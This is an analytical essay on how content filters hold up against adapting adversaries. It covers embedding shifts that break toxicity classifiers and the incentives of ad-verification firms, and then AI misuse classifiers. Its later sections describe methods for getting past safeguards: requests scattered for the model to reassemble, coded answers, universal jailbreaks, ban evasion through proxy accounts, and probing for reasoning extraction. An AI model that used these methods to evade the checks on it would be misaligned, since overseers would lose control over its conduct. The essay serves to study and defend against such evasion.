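The researchers used 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them rated toxic by people. Qwen language models turned each comment into an embedding. The researchers trained a simple classifier, like the one in the formula above, on 7,000 comments and kept 2,000 for testing. They then artificially shifted the test embeddings without changing the comments or the classifier.

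The main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 50%. The classifier started at 85% to 90%, lost less than five points when the shift was set below 0.01, and fell to about 50% once the setting reached 0.02 to 0.03.

The problem was also hard to detect from the classifier's confidence. Average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and 72% of the errors were made with more than 80% confidence. This can happen because a shift may turn a strongly negative score into a strongly positive one, and the formula gives a probability close to 50% only when the score is near zero. A company that monitored only average confidence might not realise that its filter was no more accurate than guessing.

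The shift was probably much larger than the paper suggests, however. It equates a setting of 0.02 with turning the embedding by about one degree. But in the main version of the experiment, random noise of that size goes into every one of the 896 numbers, while the whole embedding has a length of 1. The total turn is then

angle = arctan(0.02 × √896) ≈ 31 degrees

That is no longer a tiny disturbance, so the classifier's failure is less surprising. In another version, the researchers added one fixed vector to every embedding, which at this setting does turn the embeddings by only about one degree. They report that this also lowered ROC-AUC to around 50% at the largest setting they tried. This is puzzling because adding the same vector everywhere should shift all the scores by nearly the same amount, so ROC-AUC, which depends only on their order, should hardly have changed.

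The paper also concludes that models with instruction training, which teaches them to follow requests, make toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones. But it compares a small model without that training to a larger one with it, so the difference in size could explain the result.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may shift embeddings in other ways and that the typical size of such shifts is unknown. They advise retraining the classifier after every model update and testing it on freshly labelled examples, which is sensible even if real shifts are smaller. A word list doesn't have this weakness, since it will still match "cocaine" after an update.

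The experiment also provides little evidence about deliberate evasion, because a user or content farm can't add noise to an embedding directly. They can only change the text, and the study didn't test whether rewording a toxic comment could move its embedding far enough in the right direction while keeping the comment toxic.

### What an evader has to give up

An evader can get past a word list just by replacing the listed words, and a language model can do this cheaply across a whole site. The main drawback is lost readers. People who search for the plain word may not find the page, and some who do won't understand the substitute.

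A filter that reads meaning is harder to evade if the evader has to convey the forbidden meaning to make a sale. Someone who advertises drugs has to let buyers know that drugs are for sale, and a capable model may understand whatever an ordinary buyer would. The seller can use a code that only regular customers know, but new customers won't understand it. If the filter examines only text, the seller can still reach new customers by putting the message in a picture, so checking images may be worth the extra work.

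A semantic filter that checks for sex, drugs or hatred doesn't hurt a content farm, whose pages contain none of these. To hurt the farm, a filter has to check for signals tied to its income, such as the number of ads. The farm from the earlier example earns one cent per visit and pays three-quarters of a cent for the visitor. If it earns that cent by showing eight ads on each slide, as AutoBait's layout allowed, and its income falls in proportion to the number of ads, it breaks even with six ads per slide and loses money with five. It could delete leftover chatbot text for free, but it can't afford to cut enough ads to look like a site with few of them. A farm that gets its readers free from search engines could cut that many and still make money.

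By analogy, an AI company that checks meaning should make users work harder to get forbidden help, particularly if its classifier reads the prompt and the response together, because these users need the dangerous content itself and can't swap it for something harmless. But a drug seller's code has to be simple enough for customers to understand, whereas a chatbot user may be the only person who needs to read the answer. A code too obscure for a public advertisement could therefore mean only a little extra work for that user.

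## Who gains and who loses when a filter misses?

How well a filter works depends partly on who loses money when it fails. When an ad runs on a content farm, the advertiser gets little for its money, but most of the companies that handled the purchase still collect their fees. They may therefore have less reason than the advertiser to catch the farm. Company filings only partly support this idea, because the fee on one ad is tiny compared with the value of keeping a large customer.

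### How each party earns its money

The table shows the usual arrangement, though contracts differ.

| Party | Source of income | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | None here; it pays the others | Wasted money, possible embarrassment | Small if a similar slot is available | Often only the names of sites |
| Agency | Client fees, sometimes a markup on resold ad space | A complaint or a lost client | A client that struggles to spend its budget | What platforms and vendors report |
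| Buying platform | Usually a percentage of spending | A complaint or a lost client | Its percentage, if the money goes unspent | Bid requests, including those it declines |
| Exchange | Usually a percentage of each sale | Buyers who leave | Its percentage, and perhaps a publisher | Seller accounts and bids |
| Verification vendor | Mostly a fixed fee per thousand ads | Lost customers, lawsuits, loss of accreditation | Disputes with publishers and advertisers | Pages it has visited and ads that carry its code |
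| Honest publisher | What is left of the ad price | Money that goes to a farm instead | The income from the ad | Its own pages, and sometimes their ratings |

An agency can often cite its contract when an ad appears somewhere it shouldn't. Public Knowledge's *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* notes that the standard contract template from the American industry's main trade association has the advertiser decide, in writing, which contexts are safe for its brand. An agency that resells ad space at a markup may also prefer not to ask why some of it is so cheap.

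Buying platforms earn a little from the filters themselves. According to DoubleVerify's annual report, the platforms collect its fees from advertisers and keep a share. Two of them collected about 24% and 12% of its total revenue in 2025. The report doesn't give the platforms' share, but DoubleVerify's cost of revenue, which includes these payments along with hosting and some staff, was $133.5 million. That is 31% of the $427.3 million it earned from products that advertisers use before they buy, so the platforms' share must have been smaller than that. Some platforms also offer competing filters at a much lower price or for free.

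Publishers may also pay a buying platform. The Trade Desk, one of the largest, charges publishers a flat 4.5% for a direct connection called OpenPath, according to AdExchanger (2026). The Trade Desk's chief executive told investors that the fee is meant to do little more than cover costs.

DoubleVerify gets 90% of its revenue from advertisers. It mostly charges fixed fees per thousand ads, and the average fee in 2025 was seven cents, according to DV (2026), the company's results announcement. It therefore earns more from a given advertising budget when the ads are cheap. At the prices in ANA's 2023 study, $1,000 bought 400,000 ads on made-for-advertising sites or about 263,000 elsewhere. At seven cents per thousand, DoubleVerify would earn $28 on the first purchase and about $18 on the second.

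The other 10% comes from exchanges, publishers and other sellers, who use DoubleVerify's data to show that their ad space is good and earn more from it. Revenue from these sellers grew by 25% in 2025, while revenue from advertisers grew by 13%. A vendor that sells ratings to both sides could feel some pressure to be lenient, although a seller gains little from a rating that buyers don't trust.

### When does blocking pay?

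Suppose an intermediary earns a fee, f, on each item it passes and nothing on an item it blocks. If it passes a bad item, there is a chance, q, that somebody exposes the mistake, which would cost the intermediary an amount L in lost business or penalties. If p is the chance that a doubtful item is bad, the intermediary gains from blocking it only if

p × q × L > f

We can treat a thousand ads on one page as a single item. DoubleVerify would earn about 7 cents on them, and an exchange that kept 20% of a $2.50 price would earn 50 cents. The table assumes that exposure would cost either company $100,000, and shows how high the probability of a bad page must be before each company gains by blocking it. Apart from DoubleVerify's fee and the $2.50 price, the figures are illustrative.

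| Chance of exposure per thousand bad ads | Expected penalty | Vendor should block above | Exchange should block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 | 0.7% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 | 7% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.10 | 70% | Never |

The advertiser has its own threshold. Suppose a thousand ads are worth $3 to it on a decent page and nothing on a bad one. If it pays $2.50 for them, it gains 50 cents when the page is decent and loses $2.50 when the page is bad, so it should refuse any page with more than about a 17% chance of being bad. If the expected penalty is $1, the exchange would still want to sell pages with a 17% to 50% chance of being bad, which the advertiser should refuse. The vendor would want to block pages with a 7% to 17% chance, which the advertiser should buy. The same risk of exposure could therefore make an exchange too lenient and a vendor too strict.

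The model probably overstates the cost of a block. DoubleVerify earns its pre-bid filtering fees on the ads its customers buy, so it earns nothing directly from a rejected slot. But an advertiser with money left to spend will usually buy another slot, and DoubleVerify earns a fee on that one. If advertisers replaced 90% of the ads they rejected, the vendor would lose only 0.7 cents per thousand, and its threshold in the bottom row would fall from 70% to 7%. An exchange also loses less than its full fee if another bidder takes the slot.

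The model also treats each item's risk as separate, but a single investigation can reveal thousands of bad ads at once. If an exchange already sells ads on a notorious site, selling another thousand there may add almost nothing to its risk.

### What the companies' behaviour shows

The fee on a bad page seems too small to give a large vendor much reason to let the page through and risk losing a customer. DoubleVerify's 100 largest customers brought in an average of $4.5 million each in 2025. At seven cents per thousand ads, losing one of them for a year would cost the company as much as it earns from 64 billion ads.

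Saving money on inspection is a more plausible temptation. A language-model check like Zefr's costs about two cents a video, which is what DoubleVerify earns on about 286 ads, so DoubleVerify would lose money checking any page that shows fewer. The simple model leaves out this temptation because it assumes that the vendor already has an estimate of p. A vendor can save money by not making that estimate, and an unrated page doesn't look like a mistake in its records.

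DoubleVerify warns investors in its annual report that errors, or even the appearance of errors, could lead to lawsuits and the loss of customers and accreditation. Its results suggest that bad publicity has done it little harm so far. In 2025, the year Adalytics reported ads on a site that had hosted child abuse material, DoubleVerify kept 99% of its 75 largest customers, and its revenue grew by 14%, more than the 10% it had forecast. Shareholders who had brought a class action dropped it that December, though they can file again.

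There are some signs of weaker growth. Customers who had been with DoubleVerify the year before increased their spending by 24% in 2023, 12% in 2024 and 9% in 2025. But most of this slowdown came before the February 2025 report, and advertisers could have many reasons for increasing their spending more slowly. We also can't tell how many customers would have left if DoubleVerify hadn't promised page-level reports.

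A large buyer can penalize a platform much faster than bad publicity does. In March 2026 the agency group Publicis stopped recommending The Trade Desk to its clients, and the platform's shares fell by roughly 13%, according to PPC Land (2026). Publicis claimed an audit had found improper charges and features that clients hadn't agreed to. EMARKETER's *Publicis and The Trade Desk butt heads* reports that The Trade Desk denied failing an audit and said some of the auditors' requests would have breached its confidentiality agreements. The companies settled in June without explaining what had changed. The dispute was about fees, not misplaced ads, but it shows how much a buying platform can lose when a powerful customer is unhappy.

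Exchanges have also given up fees without waiting for a scandal. Index Exchange began investigating made-for-advertising sites before ANA's study, and later removed them. An exchange that cared only about the fee on the next ad would have little reason to do this, so Index Exchange probably expected buyers to leave once they discovered what they had been buying.

A study of Reddit comes closest to a direct test of whether money affects ratings. Reddit sells ads in its forums and also rates how safe those forums are for advertisers. Vargo, Hopp and Agarwal (2024) compared Reddit's ratings with scores from Perspective, a tool that estimates how toxic a comment is. According to Smith and colleagues, the study found evidence of misclassification, particularly in high-traffic forums, where potential ad revenue may have influenced the ratings.

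We would expect this pattern if Reddit were reluctant to lose income from its busiest forums, but it doesn't establish a motive. Toxicity and brand safety are different. Sports fans who swear at each other may get high toxicity scores in a forum that many advertisers would accept. If busy forums have more of this banter, their ratings will look too generous even if nobody at Reddit considered revenue. Internal messages about the ratings would be better evidence. So would a comparison of equally toxic, equally busy forums that differ only in how much advertisers will pay, or a change in a forum's rating soon after Reddit starts selling ads there.

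### What an advertiser can check

An advertiser can make a filter's misses more likely to be found by checking placements itself. If an employee checked a random 440 of the 44,000 websites where an average advertiser's ads appear each month, any one site would have a 1% chance of being checked in a given month and about an 11% chance over a year. An exchange that sold ads on 50 bad sites could expect the employee to find five or six of them within the year.

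This works only if the employee knows which pages to open. If the records list only a wiki's domain, the employee will probably look at its home page and find nothing wrong, even if the ad ran beside a racist article. Page-level records therefore help the advertiser find particular mistakes and also strengthen everybody's incentives. Records that cover only pages already labelled unsafe, like those IAS provides by default, don't have this effect on incentives.

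Checking still costs money, even with better records. An advertiser that loses $50 a month to bad pages has no reason to pay someone $500 to find them. Several small advertisers could save money by sharing the work, but each would be better off if the others paid.

### The profit in new threats

A vendor may have good reason to search for threats, because it can sell protection against them. In the annual report, DoubleVerify's chief executive calls AI slop the "must avoid" category for advertisers and describes AI as "an avenue for new revenue". The company planned to sell its social media slop filter as a premium product. Greater use of its more advanced brand-suitability product also helped increase revenue in 2025.

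This partly offsets the incentive to save money on inspection. DoubleVerify publicised Synthetic Echo and AutoBait. An exchange that earned a percentage of the farms' sales would have had less reason to publicise them.

A vendor earns more from finding new threats than from measuring its own misses. It gets good publicity from announcing a network of 200 slop sites, but would help its competitors if it admitted that its filter had passed half of them for six months. We therefore shouldn't take frequent discoveries as evidence that the filter's miss rate is low.

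### Certification as a penalty

Industry certification is supposed to increase what companies lose by being careless. If advertisers refuse to work with uncertified companies, a company that fails an audit loses far more than the fees on the ads it got wrong. In 2017 Procter & Gamble, one of the world's largest advertisers, said it would refuse partners that lacked an anti-fraud seal from the industry body TAG, and many companies then obtained one. TAG (2026) announced in March that it had awarded 196 companies a total of 307 seals, covering fraud, malicious ads, brand safety and transparency.

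That June, Adweek reported that Google and The Trade Desk had let their TAG certifications lapse and would not renew them. Google had held three of the four seals and The Trade Desk all four. Google told Adweek that it had reviewed its certifications and decided to keep its MRC accreditation instead. TAG's chief executive, Mike Zaneis, agreed with Google that the requirements overlapped and said that EY had found the same in its audits for the MRC.

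The Trade Desk's reasons are less clear. According to PPC Land's account of the Adweek article, the company considered its own controls stricter than some of TAG's requirements. The Trade Desk declined to comment, according to a later PPC Land article. Both companies remain members of TAG.

If the MRC's audits really cover the same ground, the two companies gave up a duplicate and advertisers lost little. But Procter & Gamble has also stopped requiring the anti-fraud seal and now only "encourages" it, so losing one no longer automatically costs a company that customer. PPC Land reports that TAG had its first net decline in certifications since 2018. (An opinion column by Dhalluin (2026), in *Old locks, new thieves. It's time to retire the verification rubber stamp*, calls it the first ever.)

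Dhalluin argues that fixed rules can't keep up with adversaries who adapt. Anonymous industry sources told Adweek that certification seals had become mostly for show. The video site Dailymotion still displayed them after its certifications had disappeared from TAG's registry. TAG also has an incentive to approve companies, since they pay it for certification and it may lose a fee if it turns one away.

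Companies can also withdraw from MRC audits. *Why Meta’s Exit From MRC Audits Should Be A Wake-Up Call* describes how Meta left the brand-safety audits and lost its accreditation. Scaglione, who wrote it, works for PubMatic, an exchange that competes with Meta for advertisers' money. Still, if advertisers keep buying from a platform as large as Meta without the accreditation, the threat of losing it is weak.

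### The legal risk of blocking too much

An intermediary can also get into trouble for blocking, and this became a much greater concern in the United States after 2024. GARM, the industry alliance behind the common brand-safety floor, closed in August 2024 after X sued over what it called an illegal advertising boycott. The House Judiciary Committee had also been investigating, according to the law firm Proskauer. In March 2026 a judge dismissed X's lawsuit and barred X from refiling it, because the alleged conspiracy didn't amount to an antitrust claim, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026).

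GARM had shut down about a year and a half before the dismissal. Two or three weeks after the dismissal, the FTC brought a case against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. PPC Land (2026) reports that the FTC and eight states alleged that the agencies' uniform standards had weakened competition and deprived some conservative publishers of advertising money. Proskauer quotes a declaration from the complaint that on brand safety "media agencies have to put competition aside". The FTC also argued that the conduct could happen again, citing messages in which trade association executives discussed waiting until "the dust settles after the election".

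The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) bars WPP's American media-buying business for ten years from agreeing with other agencies to restrict business with a publisher over its news or political commentary. The business also can't choose where clients' ads run by using lists based on political views, diversity policies, or journalistic standards set by a third party. It agreed to these terms without admitting wrongdoing.

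An advertiser can still ask for such a list, and WPP can apply it for that client but can't offer it to anyone else. WPP must also report to the FTC how often each publisher appears on clients' exclusion lists for political reasons.

The restrictions don't cover fraudulent content, and nothing in them obviously protects a site full of machine-written recipes. A list of content farms based on copied text or the number of ads should therefore be safe to use. A list based on an outside group's journalistic standards is riskier for an agency to adopt on its own initiative, even if many of the sites on it are content farms. Agencies may also become more cautious about sharing information in borderline cases, which would help an operator who moves from one agency's clients to another's.

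We can add this risk to the model. If c is the expected cost of wrongly blocking an acceptable item, blocking pays only if

p × q × L > f + (1 − p) × c

If the vendor's fee is 7 cents and its expected penalty for a miss is $1, adding an expected cost of 20 cents for a false alarm raises its threshold from 7% to 22.5%. That is above the advertiser's threshold of about 17%, so a vendor that was too strict would now be slightly too lenient. The orders bind agencies, not vendors, but a vendor could face a similar cost if publishers sued it or agencies stopped buying its lists.

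Critics dispute how much difference the orders will make. Public Knowledge argues that tens of thousands of advertisers, not a few agencies, ultimately decide where ads run. AdExchanger quotes an objection that blocklists affect only a small part of most brands' budgets. The FTC withdrew its demands for documents from NewsGuard and two other groups that track misinformation, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). The groups had called the demands illegal retaliation for protected speech.

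### When the seller of an AI model also monitors it

An AI company that builds a model, sells access to it and runs its classifiers is in a position similar to Reddit's. It loses income if it drives a customer away, and it controls most of the evidence about what its filters missed. The rest of this comparison is an inference from how such companies earn money, because no public record shows what a conversation their filters miss costs them.

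Closing an account is a better example than blocking one answer, which costs the company almost nothing unless the user leaves. Suppose closing an account would cost the company $200 in profit, and leaving a malicious one open would cost it an average of $100,000 in lawsuits and lost business. The company would gain from closing any account with more than a 1-in-500 chance of being malicious. If the total harm were ten times what the company has to pay for, a threshold of 1 in 5,000 might be better for society. But closing every account at that level of risk would cut off 4,999 honest users for each malicious one, so having someone review the accounts or limiting only the most dangerous answers would be better.

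The chance that a filter's miss is exposed probably varies more for AI than for advertising. Anyone who visits a web page can see a misplaced ad, so Adalytics could find many of them without the vendors' help. Usually only the user and the AI company can see a conversation. If a chatbot helps someone write a few fraudulent emails, outsiders may never learn of it. After a serious attack, however, police may search the suspect's devices and find the whole exchange. An AI company may therefore have a stronger incentive to prevent rare disasters than common, minor harm.

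Responsibility is less clear when a developer sells its model through other companies. A cloud company that offers the model generally earns more the more customers use it, and its contracts may limit what the developer can see. A reseller may serve thousands of people through a single account, so the developer sees one customer, much as an ad exchange sees a dark pool as one seller. Closing that account would stop the malicious users, but it would also cut off the honest ones and end all income from the account. An illicit reseller has even less reason to report anyone, because a report would reveal its own business.

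Outside testers can try dangerous requests and measure how often a classifier misses them, though this doesn't show what real users are getting through. A tester that depends on the developer for its next contract may hesitate to publish bad results. The FTC's order on WPP offers one way to reduce this problem. WPP must pay a monitor's salary for five years but can't dismiss the monitor without the FTC staff's consent, except for serious misconduct. The monitor also reports to the FTC every year. An AI company could fund a tester on similar terms, as long as someone else could enforce them.

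### Ads inside ChatGPT

Verification vendors have begun to assess AI conversations, but they do so for advertisers. On October 5, 2026, IAS announced that it was measuring brand safety and suitability for ads in OpenAI's ChatGPT (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot*). A small group of advertisers receives reports on how well the ads' surroundings fit IAS's categories. IAS called itself "one of the first" companies to do this and gave no date for wider access.

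DoubleVerify also wants to verify ads on AI services. Its annual report says that several dozen customers trying out such ads expect it to do so, and cites a forecast that this advertising will exceed $25 billion by 2029.

IAS hasn't explained how it measures the ads. Rijo points out that IAS could receive data from OpenAI, run its own code or examine a sample, and that the announcement doesn't describe the financial arrangement between the companies. OpenAI has said it keeps conversations private from advertisers, so an advertiser that doubts a rating can't open the chat to check it, as it could with an ordinary web page. The advertiser has to trust IAS, and also OpenAI if IAS relies on data that OpenAI selects.

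The pilot rates whether a conversation is a suitable place for an ad, which is different from whether someone is misusing the model. A widow asking how to arrange a funeral is doing nothing wrong, though many brands would rather not advertise there. A request to reword an invoice might look suitable even if the invoice is fraudulent. If a conversation is both dangerous and unsuitable, OpenAI could satisfy the advertiser just by leaving out the ad, even if the user still got the answer.

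## How do AI output and usage classifiers hold up against users who adapt?

AI companies and the UK government have tested AI classifiers by having skilled people try to get past them. Experts needed hours to get past one recent system on questions about biological weapons, compared with minutes for an earlier one. Closing accounts has worked less well, because a banned user can open new accounts, buy access from a reseller or switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

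### A classifier trained on written rules

Anthropic trained the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers using a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The rules cover permitted topics as well as forbidden ones. For chemical weapons, they forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the permitted list, the classifier might learn to block every question that mentions a chemical.

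A language model without refusal training then writes questions and answers, some that the rules allow and some that they forbid. Software translates and rewords these and recasts them in the style of known attacks, and a language model separately invents new attacks. The company trains the classifier on all of this text, along with harmless text from outside contractors. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

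The first version had one classifier that checked the prompt and another that checked the response as the model wrote it. After each token, the second classifier estimated how likely the full response was to be harmful, and the system stopped the response if the estimate crossed a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues offered 405 people up to $15,000 to attack a prototype and look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most forbidden questions in a subject. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier raised a flag. As with placement laundering, the classification was correct but the system around it failed.

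The prototype, which people tested for 3,000 hours, also refused many more requests than later versions did. The figures usually quoted for refusals and computing come from a later, improved version, which added 0.38 percentage points to the share of real requests that Claude refused and needed 23.7% more computing. In automated tests, that version stopped over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone.

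### Judging the prompt and the response together

In further tests, Anthropic's researchers found two kinds of attack that beat the two-classifier design (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). In one, the user scatters a forbidden request through harmless text and has the model reassemble it. In the other, the model answers in coded language that looks innocent to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt.

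Such methods make the model worse at answering. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It normally got 74.2% right, but only 49% under one attack method and 32.3% under another. Guessing among four options would get 25%, so the first method removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about 85%. The large difference between the two suggests that a patient attacker might find a method that reduces accuracy less, as the researchers acknowledge.

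The solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then checks the response in small batches, using the whole conversation as context. If the user has set up a code, that context includes the instructions for reading it. The exchange classifier took 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers because it used a larger model to check responses.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

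Most conversations are plainly harmless, so the next version used a cascade. A cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate, more expensive classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The first classifier can afford many false alarms, since each one costs only a second look. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two checks and e is the share of exchanges that the first one escalates, then

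cost per exchange = c₁ + e × c₂

The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. Together they therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic.

The second classifier, which uses more compute, never checks the exchanges that the first one lets through. Advertisers have the same problem with unrated pages, and the same formula describes it. If the first stage escalates 95% of dangerous exchanges, the system will miss at least 5%, however good the second stage is. Anthropic set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its recorded attacks.

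The final version replaced the lightweight classifier with a probe. A language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results, much like the toxic-comment classifier that Sahoo and colleagues tested. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example based on two publicly available models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

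Anthropic's probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. With c₁ close to zero, the formula gives a compute requirement of about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's. Cunningham and colleagues report the same reduction.

Training such a probe is tricky because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to score a response before it is finished. A dangerous answer and a harmless one may open with the same sentence, and ordinary training would lead the probe to give that sentence a middling score wherever it appeared. Anthropic's method gives the most weight to the points where the probe's score is highest, so there is almost no penalty for a low score on the harmless opening of a dangerous answer. It also averages the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger a flag.

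The probe also improves accuracy because it tends to make different mistakes from a separate classifier. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attack tests, the probe and a small classifier together stopped more attacks than two separate classifiers did. An attacker who has found wording that fools one of them is less likely to have fooled the other. But nobody in these old recordings was adapting to the probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did. Since it relies on one model's activations, Anthropic presumably has to retrain it for each new model, for the same reason that shifting embeddings can break a classifier.

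### Thirteen successful attacks, then one

Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to try to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a vulnerability as high-risk if a single method got answers to at least six of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
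|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The reduction in computation is large and clear, but the evidence for better security rests on only 21 vulnerabilities. If the final system were exactly as easy to beat as the first, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, but would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

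We can be a little more confident that judging the prompt and response together helps, because the last three systems all do it. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to those systems, compared with the 18.6 we would expect at the first system's rate. If each query were an independent attempt, luck alone would produce a gap that large slightly less than 5% of the time.

The queries weren't really independent, though. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, or one query every 32 seconds, so many queries were probably small variations on each other or came from a script. A tester who automates the search can lower the number of vulnerabilities found per query even if the system is no stronger. The classifiers also guarded three different Claude models across the tests, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards partway through.

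Four of the 13 methods that beat the first system got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own estimates. One method did this against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the paid programme did it against either of the last two systems, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. When a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak, this therefore shows only that its testers did not find one for the money on offer, and a determined expert may still do so.

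Anthropic ran the final system silently on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on December 1, 2025, to see how often it would interrupt ordinary users. It would have refused 0.05% of exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% from a year earlier, but they also measured a refusal rate of only 0.073% for the older two-classifier design, so the redesign explains little of the improvement.

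Most of those refusals were probably mistakes. If 100 out of a million exchanges were dangerous and the system caught 95 of them, as in the earlier example, only 95 of its 500 flags (19%) would be right. Anthropic could replace the assumed 100 with an estimate by reviewing a sample of real traffic, but outsiders can't.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

Anthropic developed these classifiers and organised the tests described so far, so outside tests are valuable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests safeguards by trying to get past them. In one comparison in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needed ten minutes to get a leading system to answer requests about biological misuse. Doing the same with another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

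This comparison of two systems is good evidence that strong safeguards can make an attacker's job much harder, but it doesn't measure how fast safeguards improve. AISI also found large differences between systems released at about the same time. Some recent systems failed against basic, widely available methods, while others resisted attacks for many hours. A different pair could therefore have shown a much larger or smaller change.

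The expert also did different work in the two tests, applying an already public method in the ten-minute test and inventing a new one in the seven-hour test. Once somebody publishes the new method, the next attacker may also need only minutes, at least until the company notices and fixes the weakness. The company's response time could therefore matter as much as the time needed to find the method.

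AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, which included models released up to October 2025. Most of the progress in safeguards was against biological misuse, and it was often much easier to get answers to other kinds of forbidden requests. Sometimes a model answered a malicious request without any jailbreak.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. In a public attack competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. A more capable model could be easier to misuse if it understands a language or code that a smaller classifier doesn't.

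### Patterns that no single conversation reveals

Output classifiers judge one exchange at a time, but some misuse looks harmless in every exchange. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on its dating apps. In two weeks in April, these fake people chatted with at least 25,000 users, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money. The studio also showed inspectors something different, as the bimage operators had, by switching on one part of the apps' interface only while an app store was reviewing them.

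Usage classifiers can find this kind of misuse by comparing many conversations. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, an early tool for doing this. A language model summarised each conversation, software used embeddings to group similar summaries, and a model then described each group. Analysts could look at the groups without reading individual conversations, and Clio left out very small groups to protect privacy. It helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the company's rules. Advertising filters have the same difficulty with content farms, because a single page, such as a soup recipe, can look harmless by itself.

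The largest known cases involve distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it covertly with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which stands out only when tens of thousands of variations come from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts through shared payment methods, synchronised timing, internet addresses and other details of the requests.

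In February, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September, it had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and more than 23 million to Moonshot, up from 3.4 million in the February report. The campaigns may have grown, or Anthropic may have become better at finding them. Either way, an exchange normally includes an answer, so these figures are largely counts of answers the campaigns obtained before Anthropic stopped them.

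The attributions depend on Anthropic's private records, so outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it names, and it cites their campaigns as a reason to restrict exports of AI chips.

Distillers also test which techniques work. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting it to reveal its internal reasoning. Most failed, but the company then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Lowd and Meek's spammer also learned what worked by sending test messages.

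AI makes this kind of testing easier. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, then rewrite the malware until it went undetected. The group was evading antivirus software, not an AI company's classifier, but someone could plausibly use the same loop to search for prompts that a classifier misses.

### When a banned user comes back

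Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so customers there often use proxy services that resell access. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. This resembles dark pooling, but with buyers rather than sellers sharing accounts.

Such a network can keep operating after a ban. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. In a separate case, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a research platform that gave scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

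Even so, bans can be expensive for someone who needs millions of answers. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. The number of accounts it would need is

accounts = total exchanges / (exchanges per account per day × days before a ban)

The table applies this to 151 million exchanges. The account prices are illustrative, and the higher one represents a service that requires proof of identity.

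| Days before a ban | Accounts needed | Cost at $5 each | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5,900 | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| 7 | 25,400 | $127,000 | $1.3 million |
| 1 | 178,000 | $890,000 | $8.9 million |

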